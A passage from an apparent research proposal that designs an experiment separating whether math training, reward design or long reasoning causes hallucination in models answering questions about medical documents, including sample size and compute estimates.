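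All five copies would then answer the same questions about supplied medical documents, with clear permission to abstain. Some of the questions would have no answer in the documents. Graders would check each claim against the relevant document and count correct answers and needless abstentions.

If training on mathematics displaces medical knowledge, A and B should hallucinate more than C and D. If the reward is the cause, A and C should hallucinate more than B and D, whatever the subject. To test the effect of long reasoning, the researchers could run each copy with several limits on reasoning length. If long reasoning is the cause, hallucination should rise with the limit, even though the parameters stay the same.

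The unanswerable questions should ask for a detail that the document almost gives, such as a dose for children when it covers only adults, so that a model can't pass just by spotting a missing word.

Testing each copy on about 1,100 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 20% and 25%. The researchers should also repeat each training run, because two runs with the same data can produce different models. Shi and colleagues took about 150 hours on one A100 chip to train a model of seven or eight billion parameters. At that rate, three runs of each of the four copies would take 1,800 chip-hours, or a little over nine days on a machine with eight such chips. Medical training would take more computing if a second model had to judge the answers.
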